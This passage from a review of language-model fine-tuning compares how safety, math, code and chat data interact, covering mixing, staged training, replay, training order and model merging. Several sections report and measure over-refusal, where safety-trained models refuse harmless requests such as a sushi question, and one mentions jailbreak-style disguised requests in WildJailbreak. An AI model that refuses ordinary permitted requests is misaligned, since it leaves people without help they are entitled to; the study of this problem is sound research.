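In five of the six rows, the model trained only on general data was less safe than the one trained on half of each. But general data alone still made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, except for the 1.7B model trained on Claude's answers. Before fine-tuning, between 25.4% and 34.1% of the harmful requests had succeeded. General data seems to reduce safety mainly in models that have already learned to refuse. These examples may also have taught some caution, because all the answers followed a plan that included considering a response's consequences.

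Zhao and colleagues mainly propose teaching safety earlier, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained the same models on about 200 million tokens of safety and general examples, all in one format. Harmful requests then succeeded 4.9% to 8.4% of the time, and fine-tuning on general data alone raised these rates by at most 2.8 percentage points. Two other methods that add safety-related text before fine-tuning used at least six times as many tokens, yet 14.5% to 37.1% of harmful requests succeeded against those models after fine-tuning on general data alone. More safety text is therefore not enough to make safety last, but the methods differ in too many ways to show what would be enough.

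### When safety data makes a model refuse harmless requests

A model that sees only harmful requests in its safety data may learn to refuse anything that looks like them. To prevent this, developers add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) tested this approach with WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples. The dataset has plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. It also has harmless requests that resemble each kind, such as a question about keeping raw sushi free of bacteria.

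They mixed up to 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 from the Tülu 2 mixture and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data. They first removed the refusals from the Tülu 2 data, because some answers began by refusing and then complied. In the table, the HarmBench and Jailbreaks columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the next two columns give the percentage of harmless requests the model refused.

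| Safety data added | HarmBench | Jailbreaks | XSTest, harmless | Harmless but written like jailbreaks | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 75.9 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 74.6 |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 73.9 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 74.5 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 73.5 |

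When trained without the harmless examples, the model refused 136 of 250 harmless requests written like jailbreaks, compared with four when trained with them. Without those examples, it had apparently learned to refuse requests because of their style. Training on plain harmful requests didn't cause this problem, probably because the general data already contained many plain requests with helpful answers.

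Every model in the table refused between 7% and 11% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a safety average that relies on XSTest to detect over-refusal can miss a severe case. The disguised test prompts were written the same way as the training prompts, so the harmless examples may help less with other kinds of disguise. The CoCoNot prompts in Tülu 3 serve the same purpose as these harmless examples.

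Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data while keeping the number of general examples fixed at 150,000. Adding 2,000 safety examples, just over 1% of the total, made the model considerably safer. They needed up to 60,000, or 29% of the total, for more than 95% of responses to be satisfactory, counting both safe responses to harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Earlier experiments were much smaller; Bianchi and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, combined at most 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general ones.

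Safety training can change a model's behavior with far fewer examples when it is a separate stage than when it is mixed with other data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten DirectRefusal examples. Its average on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it answered fell from 100% to 51.8%, and to 49.8% with 1,000 examples. In the WildJailbreak experiment, thousands of harmful examples raised refusals on XSTest by only about two points, because the model was also learning from 300,000 ordinary answers. The two studies use different models and ways of judging refusals, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

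Harmless examples also matter when safety training is a separate stage. Another safety dataset, R1-ACT, trains the model to decide whether a request is harmful before responding. s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on all 959 examples, but 43.8% after training on ten examples that were all harmful.

Reducing over-refusal can make a model slightly less safe. Sun and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning, with and without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding these prompts lowered the average refusal rate on three tests of harmless requests from 47.7% to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Before any safety training, the model had refused only 4.7% of the harmless requests.

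Zhao and colleagues found a similar balance in their earlier training stage when they varied the share of harmful prompts and kept the total amount of data fixed. With only harmful prompts, no attack succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general scores fell. A share of 25% gave the best overall result.

### Why the cost was so different in Tülu 3

The amount of safety data can't explain why Tülu 3 lost so little. Over two passes, the model trained on safety examples about 222,000 times, compared with 5,000 times in *Safety Tax*. Three other differences are more plausible explanations. Tülu 3 mixed its safety data with everything else, while *Safety Tax* trained on safety data alone, after the other training. DirectRefusal also has an unusually short and uniform answer format, and its answers don't resemble the reasoning model's own.

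Xie and colleagues tested whether this last difference matters. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and the response in each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the result. If a rewritten text was too long or only commented on the task, they kept the original. They did this for DirectRefusal, R1-ACT and STAR-1. STAR-1 has about 1,000 examples that reason from written safety policies. The reasoning score is the average of four tests, and the safety score is the percentage of safe responses on three.

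| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting therefore recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning score lost with DirectRefusal, with a small loss of safety. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it recovered about 60% of the lost reasoning score.

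Some of the original drop may come from how the model presented its answers. In the same evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2 on MATH-500, although the pretrained version reached 49.4 on the full MATH test after training on the Tülu 3 mixture. The scoring evidently missed many correct answers, so s1.1-7B's score of 10.2 after DirectRefusal may understate how many problems it could still solve.

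Xie and colleagues conclude that the model loses reasoning ability because the safety text differs from the model's own writing. Their evidence is that as the number of unmodified refusals grew, the model's math answers became less like those of the original model and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. But a model's answers would change no matter why it stopped reasoning, so this doesn't show what caused the loss.

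The rewriting also changed the format. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT both use a fixed template, and rewriting them in the model's own words added some variety. This raised the model's score by 30 points for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT. STAR-1 also came from another model, but its reasoning is more varied. Rewriting it raised the score by only 3 points, and training on the rewritten version still lowered the model's score by 14. This suggests that the repeated template caused much of the loss, but the STAR-1 text may also have been close to the model's own style already, so that rewriting changed little.

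A comparison with the DeepSeek models better supports the explanation based on similarity. STAR-1 lowered the MATH-500 score of s1.1-7B from 81.4 to 54.3. When Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on STAR-1, it scored 90.4, compared with 92.8 for the original. Its safety average rose from 44.0 to 82.8, so it did learn from the safety data. STAR-1 may be closer to the DeepSeek model's reasoning than to s1.1-7B's, but the two groups may also have used different training settings.

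In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models trained on Claude's answers had higher general scores than those trained on their own answers in all nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.1 points. These pretrained models still had to learn how to answer well, and Claude's answers were probably better examples. Training a model on its own answers may be useful mainly when it already has a skill to preserve.

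Their results also show that training on safety data alone doesn't have to hurt general performance. In all six rows of their table, models trained only on safety data did at least as well on general tests as models trained only on general data. However, these pretrained models had not yet learned to write long reasoning traces, so they could not lose that ability. The safety examples also contained full reasoning, and the general average leaves out GSM8K and MATH-500, the kind of test on which DirectRefusal did the most harm.

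Another result from Xie and colleagues supports the same conclusion but is harder to trust. They repeated the training with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in a compressed form. With rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B scored 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7 on safety, so it became safe with no measurable loss in reasoning. With the original refusals, all three safety scores were exactly the same as before training. It would be surprising if the model learned nothing from the original refusals when it learned so much from the rewritten ones under the same settings. If the result with rewritten refusals holds up, it would suggest that smaller changes to the weights can avoid the loss in reasoning even when safety training is a separate stage.

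The most direct test of mixing comes from reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on safety and reasoning problems together, and on safety problems alone. The model scored 93.1 on MATH-500 and 33.7 on LiveCodeBench with the reasoning problems, and 90.6 and 30.1 without them. The full method also removes the part of each safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient, much as PCGrad does. Without that step, the scores were 90.6 and 32.5. Adding reasoning problems and adjusting the gradients both seem to help a little. But even with both, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 before safety training to 33.7, which contradicts the paper's claim that the method eliminates the loss in coding ability.

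Mixed fine-tuning runs with much more safety data have shown little harm to reasoning or chat. In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, WildJailbreak made up 40% of the mixture, and AlpacaEval fell by 1.3 points while MT-Bench rose from 5.84 to 6.29. The safety data added in the Olmo 3 experiments also left MATH almost unchanged. The effect on code is less certain, since HumanEval fell in both sets of experiments.

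The large loss in *Safety Tax* therefore most likely occurred both because the model was trained only on short, nearly identical answers and because no other examples reinforced long reasoning on math problems. In a mixture, the math data reinforce that reasoning while the safety data teach refusal. Researchers could test this explanation by training s1.1-32B on the same 1,000 refusals together with some of its original reasoning data, but none of these studies did so in supervised fine-tuning.

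### The safety scores of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct

After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 89.5 on safety, while the Think model of the same size scored 65.8. The two models differ in several ways besides the Think model's long reasoning, so this comparison doesn't establish that long reasoning caused the gap.

The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, so it had already been trained on one set of safety data before training on its own. The rest of its mixture also differed, with direct answers in place of long reasoning traces. The source of the safety answers may matter too. For the Think model, the team reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 but had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning and responses. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated attacks on R1 succeeded every time. Unless the team removed all of R1's unsafe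 responses, some training examples may have trained the Think model to comply with harmful requests.

The prompts are a less likely cause, because the Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on safety with prompts from the same three datasets. However, the two safety averages may not cover the same tests. The visible reasoning isn't the cause, because the team removed it before scoring the answers.

The Think model's safety data were still probably useful, despite their small share of the mixture. OpenThinker3-7B, which the OpenThoughts project trained on reasoning data, scored only 31.6 on the same safety tests. The two models were almost equal on MATH (94.4 for Olmo, 94.5 for OpenThinker3) and LiveCodeBench (67.8 and 68.0), so there is no sign that the safety data held back Olmo's reasoning. The comparison is rough, however, because the two started from different pretrained models.

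Later training can make a reasoning model considerably safer without making it worse at math. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 64.8 on safety after fine-tuning and 68.8 after preference training and reinforcement learning. When the team continued the reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps, its safety score rose to 83.6 and its AIME 2024 score from 76.8 to 80.6.

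## Training skills together or one after another

Developers usually shuffle the data for all skills into one mixture, but they can also train on one skill at a time and finish with the one that matters most to them. The model may then forget earlier skills, because the loss in a later stage doesn't penalize it for getting worse at anything outside that stage's data. Even a short final stage can do serious damage. Huang and colleagues roughly halved a reasoning model's accuracy by training it on 1,000 refusals.

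### Four schedules for the same data

Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA models on their full math, code and chat datasets in four ways:

1. All together: one run on a shuffled mixture of the three datasets.
2. In sequence: code first, then math, then chat, with each stage starting from the weights that the previous stage produced.
3. Specialized data first: code and math mixed in the first stage, then chat alone.
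4. Specialized data first, with replay: the same first stage, then chat mixed with a small random sample of the code and math data.

They call the fourth method dual-stage mixed fine-tuning (DMT). All three staged schedules end with chat, which they consider the most important skill for an assistant. In their main results, the replay sample is 1/256 of the code and math data.

| Schedule | GSM8K, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | MT-Bench, 13B | GSM8K, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
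|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 47.53 | 5.76 | 50.94 | 5.73 | 56.69 | 6.07 |
| In sequence | 31.39 | 5.72 | 39.12 | 5.93 | 47.27 | 6.73 |
| Specialized data first | 32.60 | 6.02 | 40.48 | 5.93 | 44.24 | 6.43 |
| The same with 1/256 replay | 41.92 | 6.08 | 46.47 | 6.03 | 56.36 | 6.73 |

Training in sequence lowers the 7B model's GSM8K score by 16 points, or about 213 of the 1,319 problems. Mixing code and math in the first stage barely changes the drop, because the model still ends with a long stage of chat alone. Replay recovers more than half of the lost points.

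At 7B, a model trained with DMT scores 5.6 points lower on GSM8K and 0.32 higher on MT-Bench than one trained on all the data together. The tradeoff is much better at 33B, where the DMT model solves only about four fewer GSM8K problems and gains 0.66 on MT-Bench, reaching 6.73. But the 33B model trained in sequence without replay also scored 6.73 on MT-Bench. The higher chat score therefore probably came from ending with chat data, while replay helped preserve math ability.

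The code results are less clear. On HumanEval, the 7B model solved 24 problems after training on everything together, 26 after training in sequence, 25 with the specialized data first and 29 with replay. These differences are about as large as the four-problem gap between two runs of the same recipe. At 33B, the three staged models solved 40 or 41 problems and the jointly trained model only 31. The 33B model trained only on chat data also solved 40, so the staged models may have kept little from their code training. Much of DMT's apparent advantage may come from an unusually poor joint run.

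On two further tests, the 7B model did as well with replay as with joint training. On MBPP, it scored 19.8% with replay, 19.4% with joint training and 16.6% with sequential training without replay. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, it scored 3.6% with both replay and joint training, which is too close to zero to be informative.

### What 508 replayed examples do

Replaying 1/256 of the math and code data adds 430 math solutions and 78 programs to the 86,060 chats in the second stage. These 508 examples are 0.6% of that stage's data, so even a batch of 128 contains, on average, less than one of them.

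So few examples can't account for most of the model's final math ability. In experiments on data ratios, Dong and colleagues trained the pretrained 7B model directly on the same amounts of chat, math and code as in this second stage. It scored 16.5% on GSM8K, compared with 11.1% for a model trained on chat alone, so the math and code examples added about 5 points without an earlier math stage. They added 9 points for a model that had already trained on the full math data, and that model's final score was 25 points higher than that of the model without the math stage.

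The replay must therefore have preserved or restored something from the first stage. It may have limited how far the weights drifted, or it may have kept the model's way of answering math problems. Dong and colleagues use the same prompt template for all tasks, so a model that has just trained on 86,060 chats may answer word problems in a chat style, with less careful working. A few hundred replayed examples could be enough to prevent this. Testing the model trained without replay with a worked solution in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, since an example can restore a style much more easily than a lost ability.

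Larger models may need less replay. The 508 examples closed 62% of the GSM8K gap between the specialized-first schedule and joint training at 7B, 57% at 13B and 97% at 33B. Dong and colleagues repeated DMT with three random replay samples, and the GSM8K scores varied by only about 0.7 points at each size, which shows that the choice of examples matters little. However, they report only one run for each of the other schedules.

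### The effect of more replay

Dong and colleagues also tried larger replay samples with the 7B and 13B models. The first row below is the specialized-first schedule without replay, and the last is joint training.

| Replayed share | Math and code examples | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval problems, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.60 | 25 | 6.02 | 40.48 | 5.93 |
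| 1/256 | 508 | 41.92 | 29 | 6.08 | 46.47 | 6.03 |
| 1/64 | 2,032 | 42.53 | 26 | 6.01 | 47.61 | 6.03 |
| 1/16 | 8,134 | 43.30 | 25 | 5.78 | 48.59 | 5.96 |
| 1/4 | 32,540 | 48.37 | 22 | 5.69 | 50.18 | 5.83 |
| All | 130,164 | 45.79 | 23 | 5.63 | 50.49 | 5.76 |
| Joint training | | 47.53 | 24 | 5.76 | 50.94 | 5.73 |

The first 508 replayed examples raise the 7B model's GSM8K score by 9.3 points, and the next 7,600 add only 1.4. Replaying a quarter of the data lifts the model's math score above that of joint training, but by then its chat score has fallen slightly below. No amount of replay beats joint training on both tests at 7B.

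Dong and colleagues describe choosing the replay share as balancing specialized skills against chat. This holds for math, but code gets no better as the model replays more of it. The 7B model solves 29 HumanEval problems with the smallest replay share and 22 when it replays a quarter of the data, though the test is noisy enough that this drop may not be real.

Replaying more data also makes the whole run longer. With a replay of 1/256, the model trains on 0.2% more examples than in joint training, so training length can't explain the difference in their results. With full replay, it trains on 60% more examples than in joint training and sees each math solution six times instead of three. Despite the extra passes, it scores lower on GSM8K than the jointly trained 7B model.

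### Which skill comes last

The staged schedules in the main comparison all end with chat, so the comparison doesn't show whether an effect comes from training in stages or from ending with chat. An appendix gives the 7B results for all six possible orders, without replay.

| Order | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval problems | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, math, chat | 31.39 | 26 | 5.72 |
| Math, code, chat | 29.71 | 26 | 5.65 |
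| Code, chat, math | 48.21 | 16 | 4.70 |
| Chat, code, math | 48.21 | 13 | 4.59 |
| Chat, math, code | 37.60 | 26 | 3.79 |
| Math, chat, code | 26.45 | 27 | 3.68 |

The skill trained last always stays close to its specialist's score (49.10, 30 problems and 5.88). With math last, the model does better on GSM8K than with joint training but loses more than a point on MT-Bench. Sequential training therefore hurts math only when another skill comes last.

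The amount of later training doesn't fully determine how much the model forgets. Code has less than a fifth as many examples as math, yet chat scores are about 0.9 points lower when code comes last than when math does. With code last, they are even lower than the score of the code specialist (4.30), which never trained on chat. This fits the idea that the model carries over an answer style, because a model that has just learned to answer with bare code will do badly in conversation. When math comes directly before the final stage, math scores drop less if that stage is code than if it is chat.

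Models do worst on code when math is trained last. Dong and colleagues suggest that code and chat overwrite each other when trained consecutively because their data is similar. The long final math stage is a simpler explanation, since math always comes third when code and chat take the first two stages, and the math specialist solved only 11 HumanEval problems. Training on math, then chat, then code doesn't help decide between these explanations, because code comes last and has no time to be forgotten.

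The learning rate schedule also complicates the comparison. Most fine-tuning runs raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it toward zero. If each stage has its own schedule, the last dataset gets another round of large steps, which can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Joint training uses data for all three skills during both the large early steps and the small late ones. The paper reports a peak learning rate and a warm-up, but not whether they restart with each stage. A single schedule across all the stages would have shown how much of the forgetting comes from restarting.

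Dong and colleagues also didn't test replay with a different skill trained last. Their results suggest trying math last and replaying about a thousand chats, since chat scores improve only slowly beyond that amount.

### The same examples in a different order

The simple account of gradients given earlier predicts that order shouldn't matter. If each dataset contributes a fixed step, the steps add up to the same total in any order. Order matters because the first step changes the gradient that the second dataset produces. For datasets $A$ and $B$ with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, a step on $A$ followed by a step on $B$ gives

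$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix that describes how $B$'s loss curves. Reversing the order replaces the last term with $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$, so the two results differ by

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

This difference is tiny for two small steps, but it can build up when hundreds of steps on one dataset come before hundreds on another. Shuffling mixes the two orders, so much of the difference cancels.

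Siboni and Rostami measured the effect directly. They trained on pairs of their neuroscience question types, either in separate blocks, in both orders, or shuffled together. All runs for a pair used the same examples, number of steps and seeds, with three seeds for each order. They then tested the model on a third type it had not trained on. They recorded in advance their prediction that accuracy would be higher if the type that was more helpful according to their transfer map came last.

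The prediction held for definitions and critiques when tested on multi-hop questions. The table shows the difference in multi-hop accuracy, in points, between the runs with definitions last and the other two kinds of run.

| Model | Compared with definitions first | Compared with shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +9.6 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, constant learning rate | +15.1 | +12.2 |

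Putting definitions last scored up to 8 points higher than shuffling under the usual learning-rate schedule, without extra compute. Putting critiques last scored only 2 to 4 points lower than shuffling, so most of the gap between the two orders comes from the gain from putting definitions last.

A decaying learning rate partly hides the effect of training order. With Siboni and Rostami's settings, the second half of a run receives only about 23% of the learning rate summed over all steps, compared with about half when the rate is constant. Keeping the rate constant increased the difference between the two orders from 9.6 to 15.1 points. Multi-stage training that restarts the learning rate for each dataset should also strengthen the influence of the last dataset.

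Saving the most helpful data for last does not work as a general rule. Of the four other pairs with recorded predictions, three showed no clear difference, and in the fourth the order predicted to do better did 5.5 points worse. Siboni and Rostami also tested three pairs as controls, expecting no effect. One of these turned out to have a strong predicted effect, and again the order predicted to do better did worse, by 4.1 points. With only three seeds, they could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 2 points, so order may have mattered slightly in some of the pairs that showed no clear difference.

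These runs used only two types of question in two large blocks, the most extreme form of ordering. They also show the effect on one target at a time. A developer would need to know how performance on definitions and critiques changed, since one skill might improve while another gets worse.

### Two ways of answering in one model

Some recent models can answer either with a reasoning trace or directly, depending on a marker in the prompt. Teaching both raises the same question of whether to train them together or one after another. *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and Bloem, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 hard math problems with reasoning traces and between 375 and 6,000 grade-school problems with short solutions. It tried putting the traces first, putting them last and interleaving the two kinds of data.

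The three schedules gave nearly the same accuracy when averaged over seven ratios, with three runs at each. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 68.7% with traces first, 69.2% with traces last and 69.5% with interleaving. On the hard problems it was 20.2%, 20.8% and 20.8%, in the same order. Each test has 375 problems, so the largest gap is about three problems.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the best schedule depends on the ratio of the two kinds of data, but their results are too erratic to support this well. For example, when training started with traces, accuracy on grade-school problems was 70.0% with 3,000 short solutions, 64.0% with 1,500 and 69.5% with 750. They also report a correlation of −0.58 between accuracy in the two modes and take it as a sign of inherent tension. Across the 21 combinations of schedule and ratio in their results table, the correlation is only about −0.16.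 The −0.58 figure appears to come from pooling the schedules.

The evidence that the ratio itself matters is somewhat better. When the number of short solutions fell from 6,000 to 375 and the number of traces stayed the same, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, a difference of only about nine problems. Many of the failures may be answers cut off by the 5,120-token limit used in training and testing, since a larger model had solved the problems in this collection more than 96% of the time.

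The lack of forgetting contrasts sharply with Dong and colleagues' results, but the conditions here were much less likely to cause it. Qwen3-4B could already answer in both styles before this training. The runs made one pass over a small dataset with LoRA, both kinds of data were math, and the marker indicated which style to use. A marker may be especially useful because the model then doesn't have to use one style for both kinds of prompt.

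*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tests a schedule that, unlike the other three, combines staging with replay. It attributes this schedule to the developers of Qwen3. The model first trains only on answers with reasoning traces, then on a mixture of answers with and without them. With 20,000 examples, direct answers averaged 870 in length on MATH-500 and 1,847 on AIME 2024, compared with 2,214 and 5,654 when all the data was shuffled together. Accuracy with traces did not fall.

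The schedule resembles DMT, since the second phase introduces a new way of answering while keeping examples of the old one. The paper argues that the first phase teaches reasoning, so the second mainly has to teach when to use it. A simpler possibility is that the order and amount of each kind of data changed how strongly the model learned to write briefly. In either case, the main benefit was control over answer length, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

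### Starting a chat model from a reasoning model

The Olmo 3 team found that an earlier stage can help even when it teaches a different style of answer from the one the finished model is meant to give. The team trained an intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers directly, with and without first doing SFT on the Think model's reasoning traces. OMEGA in the table below is another math test.

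| Test | Without the reasoning stage | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.5 | 46.6 | +0.1 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 34.4 | +4.7 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 65.9 | +5.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 91.1 | +3.5 |
| OMEGA | 8.6 | 12.2 | +3.6 |
| HumanEval | 63.8 | 68.7 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | 54.1 | 57.1 | +3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 17.1 | +4.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 27.0 | 27.1 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.7 | +3.7 |
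| Average | 44.5 | 47.8 | +3.3 |

Eight of the ten scores rise by at least 3 points, and the other two stay the same. The gains in math and code are expected from training on reasoning traces. The rise in IFEval is more surprising, since reasoning data have often weakened instruction following. The Instruct stage probably reversed any such loss, because its final mixture includes more than 136,000 examples that teach the model to follow precise instructions.

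The model kept some of its math and code gains through a long second stage, whereas Dong and colleagues' 7B model lost a third of its math score. The most likely reason is that the Instruct mixture also includes math and code data. Of the final mixture's 2.15 million prompts, about 270,000 are math and 329,000 are code. These prompts work like a very large replay, except that the answers no longer contain traces.

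Most of the Think model's advantage still disappeared. After SFT, the released 7B Instruct model scored 65.1 on MATH and 20.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 94.4 and 67.8 for the Think model. The Instruct model answers directly and can't use long reasoning to solve these problems, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it forgot the underlying skills. The first stage gave it a better starting point for direct answers.

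The experiment can't show that two stages are better than one, because the model with the reasoning stage trained on far more data. The extra data could account for some or all of the 3.3 points. A better test would compare it with a model trained on both datasets in a single run, with the same total number of steps and a marker for each way of answering. The comparison is still useful to a developer who has already trained a reasoning model, since the first stage is already done.

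### Schedules in recent recipes

Recent recipes use both approaches. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model whose SFT data cover math, code, science, conversation, safety and several kinds of tool use. The researchers trained the model on all of this data in a single stage and found that it performed best after about one and a half passes.

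*Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes three stages. The first teaches general instruction following on a large scale, the second adds synthetic data for reasoning and particular subjects, and the third uses a smaller, selected set. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) instead describes training the Slovenian model GaMS3 on many types of task, including math and code, and then for chat and safety. The two models also differ in size, language and data, so we can't tell from their scores which schedule is better.

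Yang and colleagues trained on data from all areas together only during SFT. They then used reinforcement learning in stages, mostly one area at a time, and report that these stages rarely harmed earlier skills. Some scores did fall as the tasks became more complex, and they added another training method to recover them. The limited forgetting agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights much less than SFT does. A schedule that works for reinforcement learning may therefore cause much more forgetting in SFT.

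For SFT, joint training is safer when all the data is available from the start and math matters as much as chat, particularly in a small model. A final chat stage with a little replay makes more sense when conversation is the priority or the model is larger, though the evidence for larger models comes from a single experiment with LLaMA 33B. Staging also suits a developer who wants to add a skill to a finished model without repeating its earlier training. Replay adds very little training to the final stage, since Dong and colleagues' 508 examples lengthened it by only 0.6%. Leaving out replay makes sense mainly in a case like Olmo 3 Instruct, where the new data already cover the earlier skills and the developer wants the old way of answering to disappear.

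## Training skills in separate models and combining them

Lambert and colleagues used specialists mainly to estimate how well a general model could learn each skill. A developer can also combine specialists into one model by averaging their weights (merging) or by training a model to imitate them (distillation). Both methods help show whether skills conflict because one model can't hold them all or because of how it was trained. If the combined model matches the specialists at every skill, one set of weights can hold all the skills, so any drop in performance when training on mixed data is due to the joint training. A failed combination is harder to interpret because the combining method may have caused the failure.

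### How merging works

All the specialists must start from the same model. The developer subtracts the starting weights $\theta_0$ from each specialist's weights $\theta_k$, multiplies the difference by a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds the results to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

The addition takes almost no compute, so the developer can try many values of $\alpha_k$ and keep those that score best on held-out tests.

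Merging specialist models and training one model on mixed data give the same result after one small step of plain gradient descent. A step on skill $k$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_k$, so merging specialists after one step each gives $\theta_0 - \eta \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$. One step on a mixture with shares $\alpha_k$ gives the same weights, so opposed gradients would hurt both methods equally. The methods diverge over a long run because each specialist's gradients are computed at weights shaped by its own data.

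Suppose a model with two parameters starts at $(0, 0)$. Math training moves it to $(2, 1)$ and code training moves it to $(-2, 1)$. Merging the two models by averaging their parameters gives $(0, 1)$, so the changes to the first parameter cancel. If math works only when that parameter is 2 and code works only when it is −2, the skills conflict and no training method can provide both. But math might work equally well at 2 or −2. In that case the code model's parameters would suit both skills, and training on a mix of math and code data could find them, but merging would still fail.

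### Adding science, safety and code to a general model

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared merging with two alternatives on Llama 2 7B. They trained a general model on 275,464 examples from the Tülu 2 mixture, after removing the science data, the Code Alpaca data and the refusals they could detect. They then added three skills, using 61,349 examples about scientific papers, 156,526 code examples and 66,161 dangerous prompts with refusals.

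For the merge, they trained a specialist on each new dataset, starting from the pretrained model. They then added each specialist's weight changes to the general model's full weights, scaling the changes by the size of the specialist's dataset divided by the size of the general dataset. The scaling factors were 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for code.

| Model | General ability | Science | Code | Safety | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
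|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Trained further on the new data only | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retrained on all the data | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merged | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The model retrained on mixed data learned all three new skills without losing general ability, so a 7B model can learn these skills together. The merged model improved less than half as much in code and did not improve in science.

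The merged model's higher general score is also misleading, because it depends on one of the five tests being averaged. The model gained 17.6 points on TruthfulQA but fell from 32.5 to 27.5 on GSM8K and from 44.8 to 37.8 on BIG-Bench Hard. Without TruthfulQA, the merged model averages 47.4 and the retrained model averages 49.7.

Morrison and colleagues traced the science loss by merging the specialists one or two at a time. Adding only the safety difference lowered the science score by 2.2 points, and adding only the code difference lowered it by 2.9. Adding both lowered it by 9.0, to 18.8. Adding the science difference as well then raised it by 7.8 points, about as much as it had added to the general model alone (7.0). The merge therefore kept the science specialist's contribution, and the loss came from combining the other two. TIES and DARE, two merging methods meant to reduce interference,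 gave science scores of 28.0 and 24.7, so they didn't solve the problem.

In a separate comparison for safety alone, Morrison and colleagues tried five amounts of safety data for retraining and five weights for merging. The retrained model with the best balance answered 59.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the merged model answered 92.8%. But the merged model was less safe, with an average safety score of about 87, compared with 94 for the retrained model.

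The safety data contained only refusals. A model retrained on data that also included harmless examples, like those in WildJailbreak, would probably have done better in the comparison.

### Safety and general ability in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) judged merging more favorably in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on general data, on safety data, and on a mixture with 15% safety data, all in six languages. They then merged the general and safety models in four ways, including SLERP, which moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line.

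The table gives the results for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged whether answers were harmful and whether each was better than the original model's answer to the same prompt.

| Model | Reduction in harmful answers (%) | Preferred to the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General specialist | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Safety specialist | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| 15% safety mixture | 56.6 | 67.4 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 |
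| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 |

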